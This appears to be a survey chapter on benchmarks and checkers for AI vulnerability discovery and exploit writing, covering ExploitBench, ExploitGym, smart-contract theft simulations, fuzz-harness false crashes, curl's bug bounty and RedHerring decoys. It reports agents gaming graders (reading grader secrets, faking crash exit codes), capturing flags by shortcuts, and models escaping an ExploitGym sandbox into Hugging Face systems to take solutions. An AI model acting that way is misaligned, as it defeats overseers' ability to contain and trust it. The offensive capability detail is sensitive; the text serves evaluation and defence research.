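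Heelan gave two caveats. QuickJS has about a tenth or less of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times simpler, so success there does not prove that models can attack a major browser. The exploits also relied on known gaps in the defenses rather than breaking any of them in a new, general way. Human exploit writers usually rely on the same gaps, so the first caveat is the one that limits the result. To find out whether models can attack larger targets, Heelan wanted AI companies to use billions of tokens attacking software such as Firefox and the Linux kernel and to publish the number of exploits, even if it was zero.

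Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws the model had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the newer model produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts it gained control of a register, one of the processor's storage slots, which is a step toward controlling the program.

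These figures count attempts, so the 181 exploits may not involve 181 different flaws. The exploits also target a JavaScript shell, which here is the engine running by itself, outside the browser and without its other defenses. The comparison shows a very large improvement from one model to the other on the same task, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview could take over a complete copy of Firefox.

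Mozilla's security fixes become public before the updated browser reaches users, which gives an attacker time to study a fix and learn what it repairs. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Jaeho Lee, November 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The size of the target is therefore no longer much of an objection, at least where the model can start from the fix.

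### Grading one capability at a time

A test that only checks whether the final exploit works cannot distinguish a model that nearly succeeded from one that never started. *ExploitBench* (Seunghyun Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 capabilities and checks each one separately. The benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the agent receives the flawed source code, a short description and the change that fixed it, but no input that triggers it. The agent has 300 turns, each usually made up of some reasoning and one action.

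V8 keeps a web page's objects inside a sandbox, a walled-off region of memory meant to stop a flaw in the engine from exposing everything else. An agent therefore has to work in stages, first triggering the flaw, then using it to control memory inside the sandbox, then escaping the sandbox, and finally running code of its own choosing. The table shows for how many of the 41 flaws each of three models reached each stage in at least one of three runs.

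| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the code that the fix changed | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

For the early stages, the grader runs each input on both the flawed version of V8 and the repaired one. A crash counts only if the flawed version crashes and the repaired version finishes normally, so an agent gets no credit for crashing V8 for an unrelated reason.

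For the later stages, the grader sets a challenge. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the grader writes a random number to a location in memory, and the exploit must return that number. The exploit has to pass three rounds, each with a new number and a different arrangement of memory. An exploit that contains a fixed address may find the number once by luck, but the address will be wrong in the next round. One of the tests uses a 32-bit number, which has about four billion possible values, so the odds of guessing correctly in all three rounds are about one in 8 × 10^28.

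To pass the last test, the exploit must send the operating system a request that JavaScript cannot make, so it has to escape JavaScript's limits first. The request must contain random text that the grader has just generated.

An agent can submit unlimited attempts, and the grader reports which capabilities it has confirmed. This feedback gives the agent intermediate checks, which a single flag at the end does not provide. The same setup would invite endless guessing if the checker were easy to fool. In its successful runs, Mythos Preview usually had some control inside the sandbox within 40 turns and finished between turns 110 and 200.

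The grader is strict enough to reject some real exploits. An exploit that works two times in three fails the three-round rule, and the last test excludes a few legitimate ways of running code. Lee and Brumley accepted both kinds of rejection deliberately. They wanted to measure reliability, among other things, because attackers often get only one chance to use an exploit.

Early versions of the benchmark also had loopholes. An agent could read the grader's secrets from the disk, or end the program with the exit code that a crash produces. Lee and Brumley closed both loopholes, and a separate program now searches the records of finished runs for other signs of cheating.

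Mythos Preview's 18 full successes come from the basic version of the test. The model fully exploited 16 flaws in a second version, where the software prompts the agent to continue if it stops early and to wrap up as its turns run out. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, combine the two versions and count 21 of the 41 flaws as fully exploited. They work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but Lee and Brumley checked the results.

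A run with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average in the basic version. Three runs on each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited. The median success rate on those 18 was two runs in three, so luck had a modest effect.

Mythos Preview surprised the benchmark's designer by writing an exploit for a 2023 V8 flaw that worked almost every time, when publicly known exploits for the flaw worked only some of the time. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as having discussed the plan it used with the author of an earlier exploit and dismissed it as too complex.

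### Models that give up too early

Heelan's first condition requires an agent to keep searching, but many agents stop early. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) gave two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, up to 2,000 turns per ExploitBench task. Under the original rules, a run ended as soon as the model replied without taking an action, for instance with a message that further progress was impossible. This rule cut short 97% of DeepSeek's runs and 93% of MiMo's.

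When the software prompted the models to continue, the average number of confirmed capabilities, out of 16, rose from 3.1 to 4.9 for DeepSeek and from 3.0 to 5.4 for MiMo. The models' judgments of impossibility were unreliable. In runs where DeepSeek recorded a capability as impossible in its notes, it later achieved that capability 11% of the time. The rate for MiMo was 14%.

This supports the skeptics' premise that models are bad at judging their own work, though the grader's verdict did not depend on what the models believed. Kang and colleagues improved the results further by restarting the model from a summary when it kept stopping, and by having it record any conclusion of "impossible" as unproven. On the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, MiMo achieved 32% of the capabilities under the original rules, 53% when the software prompted it to continue, and 67% when these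 two changes were added.

However, additional turns became less productive as runs went on. DeepSeek gained 1.57 capabilities per run between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, about 42% of its turns were announcements that it was stopping, and more tokens mostly produced repetition. Spending more money to get more exploits, as Heelan describes, therefore works only up to a limit that depends on the model.

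### What a captured flag certifies

ExploitBench covers one heavily defended program, while *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers 898 flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent starts with an input that triggers it and has to develop that input into an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have. To prove success, the agent submits a newly generated flag that it can get only with those privileges.

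Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the ordinary programs without sanitizers, which would have stopped an exploit at its first forbidden memory access.

To count as a success, an exploit must capture the flag by using the assigned flaw. A second AI agent, acting as judge, reads the record of the run and decides whether the exploit used that flaw. The main tests had standard defenses switched off and a two-hour limit. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the defenses on.

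| Model | Flags captured | Of which by the assigned flaw | Still successful with defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview captured 69 flags without using the assigned flaw. Those flags were still evidence of a real break-in, because the agent had run code that the target should have blocked. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. More rarely, it decided the assigned flaw was useless and looked for another, in a few cases by fuzzing the program. Some of the alternatives may have been known flaws in old versions of the software rather than new discoveries.

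Someone who wants to know how often the agent can break in should therefore use 226, while a maintainer deciding whether a particular flaw is urgent needs the 157. Checking for the flag gives the first number without any judgment, but getting the second requires a judge that reads, and such judges make mistakes.

Wang and colleagues tested the judges on 58 runs that human experts had labeled. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, and one based on Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In both of its mistakes, the Opus-based judge accepted an exploit that had used an unrelated flaw. The sample had 28 such runs, so it wrongly accepted about 7% of them. For most models, both judges scored each run and people resolved their disagreements, but only the Opus-based judge scored Mythos Preview. If the same error rate applied there, about five of the 157 successes would actually have used an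 unrelated flaw. The sample is small, but an error of that size would not change the overall result.

With the defenses on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 18%. In one case, GPT-5.4 started from an input that triggered an assertion in a debugging build of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the ordinary build. It found a way to use that input to run its own code, but the exploit stopped working once the researchers restored the defenses. People sorting bug reports might easily have dismissed the input, so writing an exploit can help correct a severity rating that is too low.

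A failed attempt proves much less than a working exploit does. Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every flaw, and some of the 898 may be impossible to exploit. More time also helps some models. With six hours per task, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. Heelan's first condition describes this difference in competence.

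### Simulated theft

SCONE-bench, which Anthropic developed with outside research fellows, measures success in money. Its targets are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold funds and pay them out according to their code. The agent must find a flaw in a contract and write an exploit that takes the contract's funds in a local simulation. The test checks whether the attacker ends up with more money than before. It doesn't require a crash, so it can confirm some logic flaws that a sanitizer would miss.

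Cheng and colleagues describe an updated version with 12 contracts. Real attackers had stolen from all of them, but the thefts became known only after January 1, 2026, when the models' training data had already ended. With eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

The dollar figure is less reliable than the check behind it. Cheng and colleagues convert stolen tokens to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft, which assumes that a thief could sell them all at that price. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from a few contracts that other models could not exploit. Anthropic calculates that revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, but with only 12 contracts, one large balance can change that trend considerably. These May 2026 results are the latest for SCONE-bench.

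### Newer scores

The other two benchmarks have newer results. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, OpenAI reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not define the percentage. It might be the share of flaws fully exploited or the share of capabilities confirmed, so Sol's 78.5% can't reliably be compared with Mythos Preview's 21 of 41. Under either definition, a perfect score would mean a full exploit for every flaw.

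On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, against 30.3% for Sol, 30.4% for a later Mythos model and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. abstatisticalconsulting's *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* gives 869 tasks, so the benchmark appears to have shrunk since the paper. With 869 tasks, 42.4% is about 368 flaws. Mythos Preview's 157 would be 17% or 18%, depending on the total, but OpenAI tested its models without the time limit, so part of the difference may come from longer runs.

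A model may have read about known flaws in training, so OpenAI assembled 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026 and asked for exploits that worked in both V8 and official releases of Chrome. GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 39.0%. Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits on its turns. During these tests, GPT-6 Astra also found and used two zero-days.

Memorized flaws may explain part of the fall from 100% to 39%, but the newer test is also harder. It includes complete browser releases, and some of the 20 flaws may not be exploitable under its rules. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation from outside OpenAI, gives a similar impression. Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days there but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and none of the models tested solved a challenge in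 the top category.

### Training on flags

Developers can also use an automatic test to train a model. In the simplest method, they let a model attempt many tasks, discard the attempts that fail the test, and train the model to imitate the rest. In reinforcement learning, the test result serves as a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the rewarded attempts. Neither method requires an expert to write out solutions, which saves a lot of work in a field with few experts.

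With both methods, the model learns nothing from a task if p is zero, because no attempt passes. Graded tests like ExploitBench could help, because they would reward an agent for partial progress.

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of practice on capture-the-flag tasks. They took published files from past contests and used software to generate the settings for running each challenge in its own container, which gave them 658 working challenges. They then trained models on just 486 attempts that real runs had confirmed as successful.

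The trained models improved by up to 9.9 percentage points on three other collections of challenges, InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. This is a good result for 486 examples, and it shows that the skills carried over to unfamiliar challenges. But all three collections consist of contest puzzles, so the gains are little evidence of how the models would handle flaws in a browser. Heelan says such puzzles are not very informative about a model's ability to exploit zero-days in hard targets.

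A 2026 result does involve real software. 机器之心's *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that a team called MopMonk AI gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash further training for security work. The resulting model solved 211 ExploitGym tasks, or 24.3%, nearly 60% more than the original model. This is a bigger improvement on a more realistic test, but the figures come from the team's own announcement. We also can't tell from the score alone how much of the gain came from practice with automatic tests.

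A model may be able to write exploits without specialized training. Anthropic states that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws, and attributes these abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a developer cannot prevent the ability just by leaving hacking exercises out of training. Automatic checks may still have played a part, because developers commonly train models to write code by running it against tests, and much of an exploit writer's work, such as reading unfamiliar code and debugging failed attempts, is ordinary programming.

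### Rewarding the wrong route

A model trained on accepted attempts also learns from attempts the checker wrongly accepts. An attempt that reaches the flag by an unintended shortcut adds only one undeserved point in an evaluation, but in training it becomes an example for the model to imitate.

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) estimate how often captured flags result from an exploit. They used language models to examine the records of 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 capture-the-flag challenges, and to find where the agent first exploited the target and where the flag first appeared. A flag counted as the result of an exploit only if the exploit came first. Between 62% and 87% of captured flags met this condition, depending on the benchmark.

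Not all of the remaining 13% to 38% were cheating. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning. Human reviewers found that the model had properly worked out 115 of these flags and recalled nine from memory. More often, the flag appeared in something the agent had read from the target, with no sign that it had exploited anything. The agent broke no rule by doing this, but a challenge that allows it is badly designed if it is meant to test exploitation.

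Milner and colleagues point out that CTF-Dojo selected its training examples by the flag alone, without checking how each run obtained it. They did not measure how many of CTF-Dojo's 486 examples contain shortcuts. Filtering those out would also take some work, because the same command can be part of careful analysis in one run and reveal the flag by luck in another. A simple keyword detector flagged 28% of the genuine exploits and 29% of the unsupported ones, so it could not tell them apart.

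In the most serious known shortcut, models being tested on ExploitGym broke out of their test environment, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took solutions to the benchmark. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident in July 2026. A check that only compares strings would accept a flag obtained this way. In Scientific American, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organization Apollo Research, calls the behavior "rogue" because it went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but he does not suggest that the models had developed malicious goals.

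OpenAI later built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible ExploitGym task and an opportunity to go outside its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test checks how a model behaves while trying to get the flag, which flag matching does not measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

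## False crashes, flaws that do not crash, and decoys

The exploit tests above had a fixed definition of success. People who look for flaws in ordinary software often have no such test ready, and many now let a language model write the harness as well as the inputs. A mistake in the harness can cause crashes that no attacker could cause. Some flaws never cause a crash. Even with a reliable check, an agent may spend most of its time preparing something to check.

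### Harnesses that cause their own crashes

Google's OSS-Fuzz team built OSS-Fuzz-Gen, in which several language model agents write harnesses, run them and study the results. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has found 30 previously unknown bugs. Most OSS-Fuzz projects already have harnesses for their public functions, the ones that other programs call. OSS-Fuzz-Gen therefore targets functions deep inside the code that the existing harnesses rarely reach. Calling such a function directly means the fuzzer doesn't have to find a route to it, but it also skips any checks the program makes along the way.

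One example comes from LibRaw, a library for reading photo files. One of its functions expects the address of a complete record describing an image. The harness instead gave it a block of 0 to 2,048 random bytes. When the block was too short, the function read past the end and crashed. If LibRaw's own code always passes this function a complete record, no photo file can cause that crash.

AddressSanitizer's report is correct in such a case, because the forbidden read did happen, but it would be wrong to conclude that an attacker could cause it. The earlier point that a better model leaves the false-acceptance rate (f) unchanged depends on the harness being well made. When a model writes the harness, it writes part of the checker, so its errors raise f.

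Amusuo and colleagues ran OSS-Fuzz-Gen with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,555 functions from 336 projects. It produced 5,080 crashes, and the system's analysis agent attributed 3,583 of them (71%) to the harness. To try to prevent these crashes, they had another agent study each function beforehand and write down the conditions for calling it properly, such as how large a buffer must be or which setup function must run first. The share of harnesses that met every condition rose from 39% to 63%, but the number of crashes fell by only 5%, to 4,835. In a sample of 20 remaining crashes, 12 occurred in other functions that the harness called, for which the agent had written no conditions.

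Filtering the crashes afterwards had a much larger effect. A validation agent took the crashes that the analysis agent had classed as real and worked backwards through the code, looking for a way that outside input could cause them. It rejected 1,696 of 2,785, or 61%. One rejected crash came from a function that reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that the buffer holds at least two. The program always checks the length before calling the function, so the bug is real but outside input can't trigger it through that program. A maintainer might still want to fix it, in case another program calls the function without checking.

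The validation agent only reads code, and it is often wrong. Amusuo and colleagues reviewed 20 of its analyses and found 10 reliable. They also asked it about the same 200 crashes three times. It was consistent on 68% of them, and it called only six crashes real all three times. The 61% is therefore the share of crashes that the agent rejected, which may differ a good deal from the share that were false. Some of the rejected crashes may have been real flaws.

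### Better evidence about each crash

FuzzAgent, a newer system, collects more evidence before classifying a crash. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with libaom, a video-encoding library. A harness let the fuzzer choose between two image formats but always allocated only as much memory as the smaller one needs. When the fuzzer chose the larger format, the encoder read past the end of that memory. The crash occurred several calls deep inside the library, so its location suggested that the library was at fault. An earlier tool, PromeFuzz, classified the crash as a library bug. It had looked up the rules for the encoding function, and the harness followed all of them, but the harness broke a rule given in the description of the image formats.

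When a program crashes, FuzzAgent inspects the values in memory and uses them to decide which documentation to consult. Lyu and colleagues ran it and three earlier tools on 20 C and C++ libraries, then manually checked every bug each tool reported after its own filtering.

| Tool | Bugs reported | Genuine | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 94.4% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 99.7% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 99.1% |
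| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 20.3% |

The team evaluated its own tool against its rivals, but the libraries' maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of the 102 bugs. The evidence is stronger for seven of the 21 bugs in libaom, because they can be triggered through the library's own command-line programs and so cannot be caused by a faulty harness.

Most of PromeFuzz's errors came from a lack of evidence. In 239 of its 315 false reports, the right verdict depended on values that existed only while the program was running, which PromeFuzz never looked at. The model had the evidence it needed and misread it in only 21. A better model does help with the remaining errors. FuzzAgent normally used DeepSeek V3.2, and when Lyu and colleagues gave 20 of its false reports to the newer GLM-5.2, it correctly rejected 14. They did not also test GLM-5.2 on the genuine bugs, so it may be more likely to reject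 any report, including a correct one.

FuzzAgent costs about $3 per library in model use, and its 20% error rate would be tolerable for a team that can afford to read the reports. It is still a long way from the near-zero rate that Google's staff claim for OSS-Fuzz, where projects have used many of the harnesses for years. Even those can be faulty. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) describes a manual audit of 586 production harnesses from 70 OSS-Fuzz projects, which led to four requirements:

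- The harness has no bugs of its own, such as data left over from the previous run.
- It calls the library's functions in a permitted order and with permitted values.
- It goes through the public interface and does not bypass the library's input checks.
- It starts from code that an attacker could plausibly reach.

A harness that meets the first two requirements but not the others can still find genuine bugs, though perhaps none that matter for security.

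### Logic flaws and the loss of a near-perfect check

A good harness does not help with a flaw that never crashes the program. Carlini and colleagues called AddressSanitizer's verdicts on memory errors perfect, but they concede that with logic flaws they "lose the ability to (near-)perfectly validate" what Claude Mythos Preview reports. For example, a sanitizer can't detect that a website wrongly lets people log in without a password, because it has no information about what a login is for.

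The team says Mythos Preview found many such flaws, including ways to log in without a password or a second factor, to become an administrator without an account, and to delete data remotely. It also says the model can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it does. That may be true, but the team gives no separate error rate for logic flaws, and the judgment about what the code is meant to do comes from the model itself.

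To check for a logic flaw by machine, someone has to turn the intended behavior into a rule that a program can test. One way is a metamorphic check, which compares the results of related runs. For example, sorting a list should give the same result even if the list is shuffled first. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, because conflicting results can't both be right.

Early language models did not add rules of this sort when they wrote harnesses. *How Effective Are They?* (2023) examined 78 tasks for which models had produced a working harness. For 15 of those tasks, the existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses contained at least one check that could catch a wrong result, but none of the models' harnesses did. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) tests a system that adds metamorphic checks to existing harnesses and stops the program when one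 fails. In three hours of fuzzing, the original harnesses produced crashes in two of ten projects and the extended ones in all ten. Some of the new crashes are false alarms that need further diagnosis. These are hard to avoid because a wrong rule will stop a correct program.

### Planted secrets and scripted tests

XBOW, a company whose AI agent looks for flaws in web applications, has a similar problem, because most web flaws cause no crash. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) explains that XBOW makes the model supply evidence of a flaw, which ordinary code with no AI in it then checks. Simply asking a language model whether a reported flaw is real gives a very high rate of false positives. Vulnerabilities are also rare, so by the precision formula even a fairly accurate test would produce mostly false reports.

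The validators use planted secrets and scripted tests, so their results don't depend on how confident or fluent an agent's report is. If an agent reports that any visitor can read private files on a server, the testers can plant a flag in such a file and have a program check whether the agent returns it. If the agent reports that an attacker can make a page run a script in other visitors' browsers, a program can open the page in a browser and record whether the script runs.

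Someone still has to decide what ought to be secret, because reading a flag on a page open to anyone does not prove that a flaw exists. For the online shop in the earlier example, the testers would need two accounts and an explicit rule that neither may see the other's invoices. They also need control of the application to plant flags, so they can do this in their own copy but not on a stranger's server. The "zero false positives" in the talk's title reasonably describes claims for which somebody has written a good validator, but an agent can make many claims that have no such validator.

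### ToFu: taking the rules from a tool's description

Writing rules by hand for every program is slow, so ToFu tries to use existing text instead. It tests the tools that AI agents call, such as functions that read files or fetch web pages. These tools often run on servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. Every tool comes with a written description of what it does, which the model needs in order to use it.

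*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) treats that description as a rule the tool must follow. If the description says a file tool works within a certain folder, ToFu sends the tool many requests that point elsewhere and records which files it opens. Opening a file outside the folder counts as a violation even if the tool then returns normally, which an ordinary fuzzer would record as a successful run.

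In ToFu, a language model helps match each of a tool's inputs to one of 74 prepared checks and suggests some starting inputs. Fixed code then decides whether the tool broke that check's rule. XBOW divides the work the same way, but in ToFu the model also influences which rule applies, so a misread description can lead to the wrong test. When ToFu can't observe a tool from the inside, it has to rely on whether the tool accepted a request it should have refused. This is weaker evidence, because a tool might accept such a request and still handle it safely.

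Ananto and colleagues tested 3,405 tools on 273 servers and verified bugs in 343 of the tools (10%), spread over 118 servers (43%). They count only 253 distinct bugs, presumably because some tools share faulty code. A search for crashes would have missed some of these bugs, such as those that let a tool read files outside the permitted area or send data where it should not go.

A verified violation, like a crash, is not yet an attack. ToFu assumes that an attacker can get a harmful request to the tool, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads, but does not establish how easily that could happen in a given case. It also depends on descriptions that state the relevant limits. AI tools have a description for every input, but most older software has nothing comparable.

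### Unchecked reports: curl's bug bounty

Curl, the data-transfer tool whose maintainers found few real flaws among Anthropic's reports, had trouble with unchecked reports well before that. The project had offered rewards for vulnerability reports since April 2019, and by early 2024 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was complaining that AI-written submissions disrupted the team's work. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes many of these as well-structured reports with no working proof of concept. Tidy, well-written reports were a fair sign of careful work until language models could produce them.

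Ding and colleagues write that by mid-2025, curl had identified about 20% of the reports in its bounty program as low-quality AI output, and that only about 5% of all reports were valid. The maintainers therefore had to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw. The figures also imply that around three quarters of the reports were invalid but not identified as AI output. Some of those were probably AI-written too, but language models can't explain all of them, because a cash reward also attracts weak reports from people.

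Stenberg ended the program on January 31, 2026, which he describes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". According to the project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the reward gave people too strong an incentive to "find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The project still wanted valid reports, and in February it went back to receiving them through HackerOne, a platform for such reports, according to the website CoClaw. Stenberg also thought AI could be useful for this work. Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, cites a Swedish news site as reporting that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

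Ending the bounty reduced the reward for a false report but did not make false reports any easier to recognize. It is hard to say whether report quality then improved during 2026. The best evidence is Anthropic's reports to curl, described earlier. At least 18% of those Stenberg had reviewed by November were valid, compared with 5% in the bounty program in 2025, though more than half of the reviewed reports were still not vulnerabilities. This suggests that a strong source now does better than the average reporter did in 2025. But Anthropic is a single company with some of the best models available, while the bounty figure covers everyone who hoped for a reward, so the comparison gives little evidence about what other people were sending in 2026.

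Requiring every reporter to attach a crash would remove reports of purely imaginary flaws, but it would also exclude genuine logic flaws. A reporter could still satisfy the rule with a small program that calls curl's library incorrectly, and the maintainers would then have to work out whether the program or the library was at fault, as with libaom. A crash in the ordinary curl program, started in an ordinary way, would settle that question, but the maintainers would still have to judge whether the crash matters for security.

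### RedHerring and the cost of checking a guess

When someone sends an unchecked report, the maintainers have to check it. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Kaikai Zhang, Zihan Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes RedHerring, a defense that tries to make attackers spend more effort on their own checking. It adds harmless code that looks vulnerable to a program, so that an AI agent wastes time on it.

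The idea came from measuring how agents spend their time. The researchers recorded 300 searches of OSS-Fuzz projects by Qwen3.8-Flash, an open-weight model, and used another copy of the model to label each step as forming a guess, checking one or doing something else. Checking took 73.8% of the time and forming guesses 7.3%. The figure for checking is an upper bound, because the labeling rule counted any step that could have been either as checking. On average, checking one guess took 11.1 times as long as forming one. In a typical run, the agent made 32 guesses and began checking 24, and across all runs it abandoned 63% of its checks before reaching a conclusion.

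"Checking" in these numbers covers much more than running a test. It includes tracing how data flows through the program, working out whether an attacker's input can reach the suspicious line, and building an input that does. Nearly all of this work counts as generation cost in the formula given earlier, because a candidate is not ready for the checker until someone has built the input. The sanitizer took only 10 to 30 seconds to judge a finished input, so the numbers are consistent with the claim that machines can check security flaws with little effort. They do not cast doubt on the soundness of the check, but they do show that coming up with an idea about where a flaw might be is a small part of the work of confirming one.

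### How a decoy works

Each decoy consists of bait and a condition that guards it. The bait is a series of functions modeled on a real vulnerability from the public CVE catalog, ending in a dangerous operation. No input can satisfy the condition, so the program never runs the bait. The defender must be certain of this, because otherwise the decoy could be a new vulnerability. But if an attacker could become certain just as easily, the decoy would not waste the attacker's time. RedHerring therefore uses conditions from cryptography that are easy to rule out with a secret, the private certificate, and very hard to rule out without it.

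In a small version of one of these conditions, the program runs the bait only if it receives a whole number whose square leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 77. A defender who made 77 by multiplying 7 and 11 can see that no such number exists, because its square would also leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, and squares divided by 7 leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4. The defender also picks a remainder that is impossible for squares divided by 11, because otherwise a known shortcut would reveal to people who don't have the factors that the condition can't be met.

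Anyone can factor a number as small as 77, so RedHerring multiplies two secret primes of about 300 digits each and publishes only the product. The best known way to decide whether the condition can be met is to factor that product, and no published method can do so in a practical amount of time. The defender keeps the two primes, which are the certificate, out of the code and uses them to confirm that the condition always fails. A second check confirms that every route to the bait passes through the condition.

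The researchers put five decoys into each of 70 program versions from 33 OSS-Fuzz projects. Five open-weight models searched each version with and without the decoys, for up to three hours or 300 rounds. A flaw counted only if the model's input crashed the program. With decoys present, the models found between 38.7% (GLM-5.3) and 60.4% (Qwen3.8-Flash) fewer real flaws. They devoted 31% to 52% of their output to the decoys. The larger a model's share, the larger its drop in real flaws found, and this held across all five models, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times.

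Decoys need both the bait and the cryptographic condition to work well. The effect shrank when the researchers removed the bait or replaced the condition with a simple one that is obviously never true. Harmless code with no apparent flaw took up more of the agent's output than either weakened decoy but caused it to miss the fewest real flaws. The agent read that code and found nothing suspicious to investigate.

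In the XML library libxml2, Qwen3.8-Flash wrote that a decoy might be a red herring, but it kept returning to the decoy and submitted five inputs, none of which caused a crash. The researchers also ran this model with a warning that the code might contain decoys. In code with decoys, the warned agent found 37.2% fewer real flaws than an equally warned agent searching code without them. The warning also reduced the number of real flaws found in code without decoys, apparently because it made the agent distrust real flaws too. The total loss compared with an unwarned agent searching code without decoys was therefore larger than 37.2%.

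### Would decoys stop stronger models?

Kaikai Zhang and colleagues left out the leading Claude and GPT models because those models refused the task. The five models they tested show no clear trend. GLM-5.3 found the second-highest number of flaws in clean code and was least affected by the decoys, but the researchers conclude that ability alone does not explain the differences. They ran each configuration only once, so small gaps between models may be noise.

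A stronger model could notice that a strange condition guards the suspicious code and look elsewhere, without solving the cryptographic problem. The researchers reply that an agent that skips all such code will miss real flaws behind similar conditions. This is persuasive for programs full of cryptography but much less so for others. In one of their examples, a text-import function in the network analyzer Wireshark takes a size, repeats it until it fills 256 bytes, squares the result and compares the remainder with a fixed value. Real code of that sort must be very rare, so an agent that learned to ignore it would miss almost no flaws.

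The Wireshark decoy is also weaker than the hardness argument implies, because the size is a 32-bit number and only about four billion values can reach the condition. Without factoring anything, a computer could try them all, probably within hours, and prove that the bait is unreachable. The mathematical problem is hard when the input can be any 600-digit number, but a decoy that takes its input from a short field does not pose that problem. The designers could fix this by attaching decoys only where the program accepts long inputs, though they would then have fewer places to put them.

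The researchers tested only one time limit, three hours. On average, the decoys took about 40% of a run, or up to 70 minutes. If an agent gave up on them for good after that long, they would take only about 4% of a 30-hour search. If it kept going back, as happened in libxml2, the share might stay high. Attackers can also give each copy of a model its own file, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In a program with thousands of files, five decoys would then mislead only the few copies that started near them.

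Two rules of the experiment made the decoys more effective. First, the agents could not use fuzzers. Suspicious-looking code does not mislead fuzzers, and in the AIxCC baseline they found more than half of the planted flaws without any language model. Second, the agents received the code without its version history. Anyone can read the history of an open-source project and could see where the decoys were added by comparing the release with an older version. The defense therefore suits companies that release source code without its history better than the open-source projects it was tested on.

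For a defender who accepts those limits, the overhead is moderate. Adding five prepared decoys took 69 minutes on average, enlarged the source code by 13.8% and slowed the programs by less than 1%. RedHerring's decoys never crash, whereas Chaff Bugs, a 2018 proposal, carried a different risk because it filled programs with real but supposedly unexploitable crashes to waste human attackers' time.

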